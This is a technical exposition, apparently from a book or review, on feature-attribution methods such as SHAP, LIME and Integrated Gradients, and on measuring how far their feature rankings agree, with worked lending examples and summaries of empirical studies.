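The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. To apply it to a prediction, imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time in a random order. After each step, the analyst records how much the expected prediction changes and credits the change to the feature just revealed. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

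φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the expected prediction when the model has only the features in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before j in a random order.

If the score is min(x1, x2), the ratings are 1 and 3, and the reference is zero, revealing either rating alone leaves the score at 0, and then revealing the other raises it to 1. Each rating comes last in half the orders, so each gets 0.5, for a total of 1.

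Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the resulting scores SHAP and proved that they are the only scores of this additive form with three properties. First, the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction. Second, a feature missing from the case gets a score of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before when added to any set of other features, its score does not fall. The proof takes v as given, so the user still has to decide what the model predicts when a feature is absent.

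#### Marginal and conditional absence

Under marginal absence, the analyst fills in the missing features with values from other cases, regardless of the known features, and averages the predictions. Under conditional absence, the values come only from cases whose known features resemble those of the case being explained.

Marginal and conditional absence can give different scores even for a very simple model. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 times income in thousands of euros, and the data also contain taxable income, which is identical to income but which the model doesn't use. For an applicant who earns €50,000, the prediction is 25 and the average prediction is 20, so the two features share 5 points. Under marginal absence, revealing taxable income doesn't change the prediction, so income scores 5 and taxable income scores 0. Under conditional absence, revealing either feature also reveals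 the other, so whichever comes first gets all 5 points. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores 2.5.

Sarpong and Commey summarise a dispute over whether marginal or conditional absence is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal absence for almost all purposes because conditional absence confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional absence in risk management because marginal absence runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, where its output may be meaningless. Conditional absence can credit a feature that the model ignores. This misleads a borrower who wants to know what the lender's formula did, but it may be exactly what an auditor needs when looking for stand-ins for a protected characteristic. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

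SHAP scores can use either conditional or marginal absence. Lundberg and Lee defined the scores with conditional absence, then assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible, and the general-purpose software uses marginal absence by default. Marginal absence also needs a background sample, and the choice of sample matters just as the comparison group does in a credit notice. If the lender compares the applicant with refused applicants who earn €30,000 on average, income scores 10 instead of 5.

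#### Kernel, tree and linear versions

An exact calculation covers every set of features. Twenty features have about a million sets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly twenty features. Beyond that, an analyst can sample random orders of the features, but halving the error takes four times as many samples.

KernelSHAP, which works for any model, gets all the Shapley values from one weighted regression, much as LIME does. The weight of a set S is

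(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or of nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has 0.0014. The regression therefore learns most from cases where nearly everything is absent or nearly everything is present, whereas LIME favours only the latter. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two weightings and found that they divide non-linear effects differently among the features. The cost of KernelSHAP is the number of sampled sets times the size of the background sample. With 2,000 sets and 100 background cases, a single explanation takes 200,000 predictions.

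TreeSHAP does not need to sample sets of features, and its running time grows with T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. A model of 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5 needs on the order of 400,000 steps. The user still chooses how to treat absent features. One option weights the branches at a split on an absent feature by the share of training cases that went each way, which approximates conditional absence. The other fills in values from a background sample, which gives marginal absence. The two options return different scores when features are correlated, so the name "TreeSHAP" alone does not identify the calculation.

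For a linear model with coefficients w_j, the scores are φ_j = w_j(x_j − mean_j). Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the starting value, but the starting value plus the scores equals the prediction only if the starting value is the average prediction.

Sampling noise can reorder features with similar scores. Goldwasser and Hooker developed a test for whether the top K features would stay on top with unlimited sampling. They also developed procedures that keep sampling until the answer is clear at a chosen error rate. For both KernelSHAP and LIME, these procedures are a better guide to the number of samples than a software default.

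### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A neural network's gradient with respect to its inputs is used like a linear model's coefficients. Multiplying each feature's value by its gradient gives a score, x_j · ∂f/∂x_j, known as gradient times input. Computing the scores takes one backward pass through the network, however many features there are.

The gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the case being explained. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. A network's output is often similarly flat when it gives an answer a probability close to 1.

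Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference x′ to the case x:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a reference of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. The exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), so if the computed total differs, the calculation took too few steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, sampling Shapley values would take 10,000 runs of the network for a single ordering of the pixels.

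Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ even from the same reference. For min(x1, x2) with ratings of 1 and 3, x1 is the smaller rating all along the line from the reference to the input, so Integrated Gradients assigns the full score of 1 to x1 and nothing to x2. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each because the score needs both ratings, whereas Integrated Gradients credits only the one that limits it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

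The choice of reference matters at least as much as the formula. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and an all-zero vector for text, and advise checking that the model's output for the reference is close to zero. But with a black reference, every black pixel scores zero, because x_j − x′_j is zero there, even when the network recognises an object by its dark parts. A variant averages the scores over many references drawn from the data, which takes more computation. None of these gradient methods suits decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

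### Probability or log-odds

A classifier usually computes a score on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), and then converts it to a probability p. Local methods can explain either the score or the probability. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability, while Sarpong and Commey define attributions for the score before conversion.

Converting log-odds to probabilities compresses differences near 0 and 1. A feature that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but one of 0.982 only to 0.998. Suppose income mainly affects applicants whose outcome is already almost certain, while bankruptcy mainly affects those whose outcome is uncertain. A global ranking of averaged scores could then put income first on the log-odds scale and bankruptcy first on the probability scale, even with the same model and method.

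### Where built-in and post-hoc scores must agree

For a linear model, the main post-hoc methods all reduce to simple formulas in the coefficients. The table applies them to the lender's formula, f = 0.5·x1 + 3·x2 − 1·x3, and the applicant with an income of 50, two years in the job and one credit application.

| Post-hoc score | x1 (income) | x2 (years in job) | x3 (applications) | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
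| LIME without binning | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | coefficient |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 200 | 18 | 32 | 2 × (coefficient × standard deviation)² |
| Gradient times input; Integrated Gradients from zero | 25 | 6 | −1 | coefficient × value |
| SHAP; Integrated Gradients or leave-one-out from the mean | 5 | 0 | 4 | coefficient × (value − mean) |

The scores in the last row add up to 9, the difference between the applicant's 30 and the average of 21. SHAP gives these figures for any linear model under marginal absence, and under conditional absence if the features are independent. Integrated Gradients gives the same figures because a linear model's gradient is constant, so averaging it along the line returns the coefficient.

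The first three rows reproduce the rankings by raw coefficient, by coefficient times standard deviation and by coefficient times value, so choosing a post-hoc method means choosing between those rankings. The figures for permutation importance hold only if prediction errors are uncorrelated with the feature, as they are on the training data of an unpenalised least-squares model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) derives the general link between permutation importance and linear coefficients.

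This kind of agreement follows from algebra, so it isn't independent evidence that a ranking is right. In the example with two brain sensors, SHAP multiplies the second sensor's weight by how far its reading is from the average, so it also assigns importance to a sensor that records only the disturbance.

LIME recovers the coefficients only without binning, because it then fits one linear model to the output of another. If the software standardises the features first, it returns the coefficients times the standard deviations. With binning, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that each score converges, as the number of samples grows, to

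w_j × (average of feature j in the applicant's bin − mean of its averages in the other bins)

Suppose the sampled incomes, in thousands of euros, average 15, 33, 47 and 65 in the four bins, and the top bin starts at 54. The applicant earning €50,000 is in the third bin, so income scores 0.5 × (47 − 37.7), or about 4.7, close to SHAP's 5. An applicant earning €55,000 is in the top bin, so income scores 0.5 × (65 − 31.7), or about 16.7, while SHAP's score rises only to 7.5. A €5,000 raise therefore more than triples the bin-based score, although the formula gives every euro the same weight.

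With five bins instead of four, the middle bin's average can equal the mean of the others, which makes the score zero whatever the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10. Moving from four bins to five brought all ten scores close to zero for the case they explained. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) had already found, in a simplified version of LIME, that changing a parameter could make important features disappear. An analyst can check a LIME set-up by first running it on a linear model, where the right answer is known. The R package iml does no binning, so its LIME results can differ from those of a tool that does, even on a linear model.

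For logistic regression, the correspondences for the local scores hold on the log-odds scale but not for probabilities. Some of them also extend beyond linear models. In an additive model, each feature has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of the curves. When features are independent, SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the features involved (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*). An additive model has no joint effects, so a feature's SHAP value is then the height of its curve above the curve's average. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *GRANITE* that methods measuring the same kind of influence agree when the model has no interactions and the features are independent, but most models that need a post-hoc explanation meet neither condition.

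#### Forests

For forests, impurity importance can equal a Shapley value, but only under strict conditions. The tree with ten cases, in which the credit for features A and B depended on which came first, illustrates the connection. A forest that chose the order at random would average the two results, giving A 0.389 and B 0.111. The Shapley value also averages a feature's contribution over all orders.

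Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, proved that a feature's impurity importance equals its Shapley value when v(S) is the mutual information between the features in S and the outcome, meaning how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The proof assumes unlimited data and an unlimited number of trees, each of which chooses every split's feature entirely at random and grows to full size. All the features and the outcome must be categorical, each split must create a separate branch for every category, and the impurity measure must be entropy.

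Ordinary random forests break several of these conditions. Their trees use binary splits and choose the best of several features at each split, so a strong feature can keep a slightly weaker one from being chosen. Sutera and colleagues call this masking. With fully grown trees and unlimited data, the importances still add up to the total information, and irrelevant features still get zero. But a relevant feature can also get zero, and two features that carry the same information in every combination can get different scores.

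A post-hoc score computed on the same forest may not reveal the problem. Sutera and colleagues trained forests to recognise digits on a seven-segment display and compared impurity importance with SAGE, a method that uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among its features. Under both methods, two segments gained importance at the expense of the others as the trees compared more features per split. The bias was in the trees themselves, so SAGE and TreeSHAP reflected it accurately.

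The equality also concerns information about the outcome, whereas TreeSHAP divides up a prediction. The result therefore gives no reason to expect XGBoost's total gain to match averaged SHAP values.

### Five choices behind a local score

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey trace the differences among local methods to five choices. The taxonomy covers only methods that divide a prediction into one contribution per feature, so it excludes permutation importance.

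| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model predicts when features are absent | SHAP in all its versions |
| Reference | What the case is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | The route from the reference to the case | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered cases count as nearby | LIME, leave-one-out |
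| Conservation rule | What total each layer of a network passes back to the one before | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the inputs. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the output and a reference output.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. The lender's formula supports their argument. Moving the reference for Integrated Gradients from the average applicant to zero raises income's score from 5 to 25 and drops credit applications from second place to last, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same. However, two analysts could make the same five choices and still get different rankings because one explained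 probabilities and the other log-odds, or because one drew too few samples.

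## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Two rankings can agree by one measure and disagree by another, such as the number of features shared by their top-five lists and the correlation between their full orderings. To interpret a reported level of agreement, a reader needs to know which measure was used, how many features were ranked and how much agreement chance alone would produce.

### One pair of rankings, nine values

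Suppose a lender's linear model has six features. For one applicant, each feature's SHAP score is again coefficient × (value − mean), and its LIME score, computed with standardised features and no binning, is coefficient × standard deviation. The ranks below are based on the absolute values of these scores.

| Feature | SHAP score | LIME score | SHAP rank | LIME rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | +8 | 1 | 1 |
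| Credit history | +4 | +4 | 2 | 4 |
| Recent applications | −3 | −6 | 3 | 2 |
| Savings | +2 | +5 | 4 | 3 |
| Years in job | +1 | +1 | 5 | 6 |
| Age | +0.5 | +2 | 6 | 5 |

Income has opposite signs because a higher income raises the score, but this applicant earns less than average.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 84 percent counted different top features, 76 percent different signs, 72 percent a different order among the top features, and 64 percent a different order between particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which use the size of the scores only to rank features. The table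 applies these six and three other common measures to the lender's example, using the top three features wherever a measure needs a cut-off.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k Jaccard | shared features ÷ all features named | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Feature agreement* | shared features ÷ k | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rank agreement* | shared features in the same position ÷ k | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Sign agreement* | shared features with the same sign ÷ k | 1/3 = 0.33 |
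| Signed rank agreement* | shared features with the same position and sign ÷ k | 0/3 = 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement* | pairs of features in the same order ÷ all pairs | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Rank correlation* (Spearman's rho) | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank | 0.77 |
| Kendall's tau | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Kendall's W | 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), for m rankings of n features | 0.89 |

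\* One of the six measures of Krishna and colleagues.

For Kendall's W, an analyst adds up each feature's ranks; S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average.

The top-k measures suit a reader who will see only a short list. Jaccard and feature agreement contain the same information when both lists have the same length, but a Jaccard of 0.50 means the lists share two-thirds of their features, not half. Both measures treat a feature that just misses the cut as absent. In the example, credit history ranks fourth for LIME, so when the lists are extended from three features to four, they contain the same features and the Jaccard rises from 0.50 to 1.

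Rank agreement is so strict that it can exaggerate a difference. If one method puts a new feature first and moves the others down a place, rank agreement on the top five falls to zero even though the lists share four features. Low sign agreement may only show that the methods measure different things, as with the applicant's income.

### Problems with correlating whole rankings

Rho and tau give the bottom of a ranking as much weight as the top. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that, in a list of 26 features, swapping the first two changes either measure as much as swapping the last two. Each swap reverses one of 325 pairs, so tau is still 0.99 even when the swap changes which feature ranks first.

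Tau can also be low when two methods agree on the most important feature but order the unimportant ones differently. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) uses the example "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two hypothetical methods score "great" at 1.00 and 0.80, and both score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43, although a reader would take the same message from both. Pearson's r, which correlates the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

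Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson's r, and *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) had already switched to it because of noise among the low ranks. But a single large score can determine r, so 0.99 is almost no evidence about the other six words. Jukić and colleagues also found that r was higher than tau in experiments with real models, and took this as a sign that tau understates agreement. Part of the gap arises because the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed scores, an r of 0.45 corresponds to a tau of 0.30, and one of their comparisons gave an r of 0.45 and a tau of 0.31. In others, the gap was larger than the difference in scales would explain. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports similar results with tau, rho and r, so the choice does not always matter.

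Another option is to keep the ranks but give more weight to the top ones. Among other measures, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses average overlap, which is the share of features that the two rankings have in common at each depth, averaged over the depths. In the lender's example, the shares are 1, 1/2 and 2/3 for the top one, two and three features, so the average overlap is 0.72.

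Kendall's W can compare several rankings at once, such as those from ten versions of a model. Its average for m random rankings is 1/m, which is 0.5 for two rankings and 0.1 for ten, although *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a value of 0 as essentially random rankings. Two rankings score 0 only if one is the reverse of the other. The lender's W of 0.89 therefore suggests closer agreement than there is, since it corresponds exactly to the rho of 0.77.

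### How much agreement chance produces

Two random lists of k words from a text with n different words share k²/n words on average, because each word on one list has a k/n chance of appearing on the other. Two random top-ten lists from 80 words therefore share 1.25 words on average, as do two random top-five lists from 20 words. This gives a Jaccard value of 1.25/18.75, or about 0.07, for the longer text and 1.25/8.75, or about 0.14, for the shorter one. A value of 0.14 is thus about twice the chance level in the longer text but at chance level in the shorter one, so raw overlaps are not comparable across texts of different lengths.

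Lai and colleagues accounted for chance overlap by drawing random lists 100 times and plotting their average similarity next to the real results. They compared up to ten words for reviews averaging 135 or 164 tokens, and up to five for sentences averaging 20. Longer texts usually had less overlap, but chance would produce some of this decline, because two random lists of k words from a text of n words share k²/n words on average, and this falls as n grows.

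The burrito review has about 55 different words, so two top-ten lists drawn at random from them would share 1.8 words on average. BERT's built-in and LIME lists share one word, and random lists share one or none about 40 percent of the time. The SVM's two lists share five, and random lists would share that many about 1 percent of the time.

When a dataset has few features, two lists of top features can overlap substantially by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared top-five lists on a dataset with seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement, the fraction of features they share, cannot fall below 0.60, and it averages 0.71 for random lists. Rank agreement also requires shared features to be in the same position, and it averages only 1/7, or 0.14, for random lists. Chance therefore accounts for some of the gap between the two measures on this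 dataset.

Kuncheva's index corrects the overlap for chance. For two lists of k features that share o out of a total of t, *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) gives it as

(o·t − k²) / (k(t − k))

The index is 0 when two lists overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. If two top-ten lists from a set of 80 words share four words, they score 0.31. If two top-five lists from a set of 20 words share two, they score 0.20, although both pairs overlap by 40 percent. Fleiss' kappa, which *Rashomon in the Streets* uses to compare the top features of several models, reduces to the same formula for two rankings. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared seven measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, and the only measure that doesn't correct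 for chance differed strongly from the rest.

Rho and tau average 0 for random rankings, and pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5, but with few features the values vary widely. About one random pair in 20 would reach the lender's rho of 0.77. With many features, even weak agreement is statistically significant. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, correlated attention weights with gradients for two collections of film reviews, one of single sentences averaging 19 tokens and one of full reviews averaging 179. For negative reviews, the mean tau was 0.40 for the sentences and 0.37 for the full reviews, but the correlation was significant for 59 percent of the sentences and all of the full reviews. With 19 tokens, tau must exceed about 0.33 to be significant at the 5 percent level, but with 179 tokens 0.10 is enough. The proportion of significant correlations therefore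 mostly reflects the length of the texts.

### Choosing k

The agreement expected by chance rises with k, and the measured agreement usually rises too. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a low k leaves out important words, while a high k adds unimportant ones and inflates agreement.

The choice of k can also change which methods appear to agree. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) compared six methods on sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens. With a fixed k, LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients showed the highest agreement. They then let k vary with each text and method by counting only words that scored above the text's average and above both neighbours. This selected an average of 4.5 words for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients,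 and the first three methods lost their advantage. Analysts can guard against this dependence on k by reporting agreement for several values of k, with the chance level for each.

### Making the scores comparable

Before comparing two rankings, an analyst has to check that both explain the same output and use the same features. Methods that share a name may still compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey cite a catalogue of four different Shapley values for explaining models, which give different results even on simple examples.

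Sign agreement cannot be computed for unsigned scores such as attention weights. The other measures need both rankings to order features by the absolute size of their scores. If an analyst sorted the lender's SHAP scores from most positive to most negative and compared them with the LIME ranking by absolute size, income would move from first to last in the SHAP ranking and rho would fall from 0.77 to −0.54.

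**Zeros and ties.** LIME with a word limit, L1-penalised models and tree models can give most features a score of zero. Software may then list the zeros in column order, which creates false agreement. Suppose two methods each give non-zero scores to five of 100 features, with no overlap between the two sets. If both list their other 95 features in column order, tau is about 0.80. The variant tau-b, which leaves tied pairs out of the count and adjusts the total, is −0.05. Top-k lists have a similar problem when fewer than k features have non-zero scores, because features with zero scores fill the remaining places.

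BERT splits some words into several tokens, while an SVM has one coefficient per word, so Lai and colleagues added up the attention on each word's tokens. When a token spanned two words, they divided its attention between them in proportion to the overlap. Unlike averaging, adding favours words with many tokens. For the LSTM, they averaged the attention over repeated occurrences of a word, because the SVM scores each word only once.

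If two features carry nearly the same information, two methods can each pick a different one and appear to disagree. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an importance score for dependent features, recommends reporting the overlap between groups of interchangeable features separately, alongside the exact overlap.

An analyst can compute agreement for each case and average the results, as Krishna and colleagues did, or average each method's scores across cases first and compare the two global rankings. Suppose one method scores income 3 and credit history 1 for applicant A, and income 1 and credit history 2 for applicant B. A second method gives A's scores to B and B's scores to A. The methods disagree about the order of the features for both applicants, yet both average 2 for income and 1.5 for credit history, so their global rankings are identical. Agreement between global rankings is therefore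 weak evidence that the methods agree about an individual applicant. A per-case average needs a measure of spread, since agreement can vary widely between cases, as in Jain and Wallace's results, where the mean tau was 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.21.

### When the measure reverses the conclusion

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. The data had 5,964 shipments and 47 features, 43 of them yes-or-no indicators for the destination country and product group. They trained each model 100 times on different splits of the data. For the first 20 runs, they ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and compared all 190 pairs of rankings for each model.

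Over all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable model, with a mean rho of 0.917. The two tree ensembles, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. The order reversed on the top five features. Gradient boosting had the highest mean Jaccard, at 0.80, followed by the random forest at 0.76, while a small neural network had 0.38. Two random top-five lists from 47 features would have a Jaccard of about 0.06 on average.

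Balfaqih and Arief attribute the low rho of the tree ensembles to the many features with scores near zero, whose order changes with every training run. These changes do not matter to a logistics team that reads only the top five features. For that team, the tree ensembles are the steadier choice and were also the most accurate models. Someone who needs the whole ranking, for example to compare all 38 destination countries, has more reason to prefer the linear model.

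Comparisons between different models showed the same pattern. Rho ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, largely because most features barely mattered in any of the models. The mean top-five Jaccard was only 0.44, or about three shared features out of five, and ranged from 0.11 to 1.00. Reporting only rho would have made it seem that the choice of model hardly affects the explanation.

The study also includes a real case of the sign problem that the lender's example illustrates. For one air shipment, SHAP gave the quantity ordered a positive score in most of the models, while LIME gave it a negative one. SHAP compared the quantity with those of other shipments, and LIME measured the effect of a small change in it. Balfaqih and Arief see no contradiction, but the opposite signs would count as a disagreement under sign agreement.

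### Sampling error in the ranks

Two methods may disagree partly because each method's own ranking varies from run to run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and the same cases with different background samples of 100 cases. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset with ten features, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of the comparisons between two runs.

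The conclusion again depended on the measure. Hwang and colleagues compared the differences between runs with those expected from a randomised model. Almost none of the comparisons on this dataset exceeded that benchmark when measured by the distance between raw scores, but between 10 and 65 percent did when measured by top-three Jaccard, depending on the model and the sampling method. These percentages are less informative than the 42.9 percent because the benchmarks depend on parameters the researchers chose. Summarising the background data by clustering made the runs much more consistent, but made the top three features less similar to those obtained with the full background. An analyst who compares SHAP with LIME should therefore first measure how well SHAP rankings agree between runs. If two SHAP runs share only three of their top five features, an overlap of three between SHAP and LIME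 is no evidence that the methods differ.

Global rankings also depend on which cases an analyst averages over. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations from a bike-rental dataset and used SHAP to rank the features of the same XGBoost model on each sample. One order appeared in 69.4 percent of the samples. Another, with month and working day in different positions, appeared in 29.1 percent.

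To address this, they give each feature a range of ranks. They test every pair of features for a difference in mean importance and correct for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that are significantly more important, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number that are significantly less important. The top-k set includes every feature that could rank in the top k, so it may contain more than k features. Because 20 features require 380 one-sided tests, the correction makes the ranges wide.

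Goldwasser and Hooker avoid most of this loss with tests that account for the analyst having picked the top feature because it scored highest. One procedure tests whether the top feature really ranks above all the others, then tests the second against those below it, and so on until a test fails. The result is the number of top ranks the data support. Another fixes k in advance and tests every feature in the top k against every feature outside it, ignoring the order within the set.

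They checked both procedures on neural networks for five datasets, using 30 cases from each and 50 SHAP runs per case. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit, although the tests assume independent scores and KernelSHAP scores are slightly correlated. The tests also showed that little of a ranking may be reliable. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, at an error rate of 5 percent, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases.

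More sampling can settle a close ranking, but the cost rises quickly as the gap narrows. Goldwasser and Hooker estimate the number of samples needed to separate features i and j as

n = (z / (φ_i − φ_j))² · (σ_i² + σ_j²)

where φ is a feature's score, σ is the standard deviation of a single sample and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5 percent. If two features score 0.30 and 0.25 and both have a σ of 0.5, each needs about 770 samples. Halving the gap raises this to about 3,070.

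Adding samples and repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds raises the chance of a false positive. To avoid this, StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features in doubt and draws new ones. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples but uses a stricter test designed for repeated checking. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, it often failed to confirm the order of the top five features within its budget. Both methods treat the trained model as fixed, so a feature they confirm as first could still rank lower after retraining.

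## Tabular data: one model, several methods

Software engineers train models to predict which files contain defects, then use the feature rankings to decide what to test. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe two studies that reached opposite conclusions about features measuring a file's position in a program's network of dependencies. Zimmermann and Nagappan tested the coefficients of a logistic regression and found that these features were strongly related to defects. Premraj and Herzig also used logistic regression but ranked the features by a different method, and found almost no relationship. The second study may have refuted the first, or the results may differ because the methods did.

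### Built-in scores against SHAP and permutation importance

To measure how much rankings depend on the method, Rajbahadur and colleagues ranked the features of 18 software defect datasets by built-in scores, SHAP and permutation importance. They removed correlated and redundant features, then trained and tuned six types of model on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They dropped one type, based on rules, because it was not accurate enough. For each of the other five, they used a statistical test to combine the 100 sets of scores from each method into one ranking. Each ranking therefore reflects 100 fitted models and is less noisy than one from a single model.

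SHAP and permutation importance agreed closely. Kendall's tau between them was at least 0.5 in every comparison, and above 0.6 in all but one. The median Jaccard similarity of their top-three lists was above 0.75 on all but two datasets.

The built-in scores agreed less well with these two methods, and the degree of agreement depended on the model. The table gives the median agreement across the datasets.

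| Model | Same top feature | Top-three overlap | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | high | medium | strong |
| Random forest | high | medium | strong |
| Neural network | low | small | moderate |
| Single decision tree | low | medium | weak |
| Penalised logistic regression | high | small | weak |

A strong tau is above 0.6 and a weak one is at most 0.3. A medium overlap is a Jaccard between 0.5 and 0.75, and a small one is above 0.25 but no more than 0.5. Even two top-three lists that share two features count as a small overlap, because their Jaccard is only 0.5.

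For the neural network and the single tree, the built-in score and the post-hoc methods ranked different features first on at least half the datasets. For logistic regression, they agreed on the top feature on most datasets, but tau was weak. One possible reason is the penalty, which can set many coefficients to zero and leave the lower ranks without a meaningful order.

The strong result for random forests needs some caution. Rajbahadur and colleagues compare "classifier-specific" methods with "classifier-agnostic" ones, but for random forests the classifier-specific category includes both Gini importance and the permutation score that the forest's own software calculates. If the software returned the permutation score, part of the agreement came from comparing permutation importance with itself.

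The least agreement was among the built-in rankings of the five different models. On no dataset did all five name the same top feature, and on five datasets no feature appeared in all five top-three lists. This overlap is a strict measure, because one dissenting list is enough to bring it to zero. But Kendall's W, which uses the whole rankings, was also low, with a median of 0.27 and a range from 0.13 to 0.70. Five random rankings would average 0.20, and five of the datasets fell below that. Leaving ties aside, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of m rankings is

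(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For five rankings, a W of 0.27 corresponds to an average pairwise Spearman correlation of only 0.09. However, both the model and the method vary here, so these figures do not measure how much of the disagreement comes from the built-in scores.

Rajbahadur and colleagues advise against swapping built-in and post-hoc methods when replicating a study. They also do not call SHAP and permutation importance interchangeable, because even a small difference in rank could change which code a team tests first.

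### Six post-hoc methods on single predictions

Methods often disagree when explaining a single prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS and German Credit. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predict whether a commercial risk score rated each defendant high-risk. German Credit has 20 features. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a boosted tree model on each dataset. They drew enough samples for LIME and KernelSHAP that drawing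 more would hardly have changed the scores, so sampling noise is not the main cause of the disagreement.

On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second, whatever the measure or the number of top features. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants.

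The groups match what the methods return for a linear model. The first pair returns each feature's coefficient, and the second pair, with a reference of zero, returns the coefficient times the feature's value. For logistic regression, methods in the same group must rank the features identically even when they explain probabilities, because converting from log-odds multiplies every feature's score by the same number. The order can differ between the groups, as it did with the lender's formula.

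Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because methods make more, and more varied, errors when they approximate a complex model. That may be true, but it cannot explain why gradient methods disagree on logistic regression, where the gradients are exact. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) repeated the COMPAS comparison, found similar disagreement, and attributed it mainly to differences in what the methods measure rather than in their quality. Sarpong and Commey likewise say it would be strange if a plain gradient and KernelSHAP agreed.

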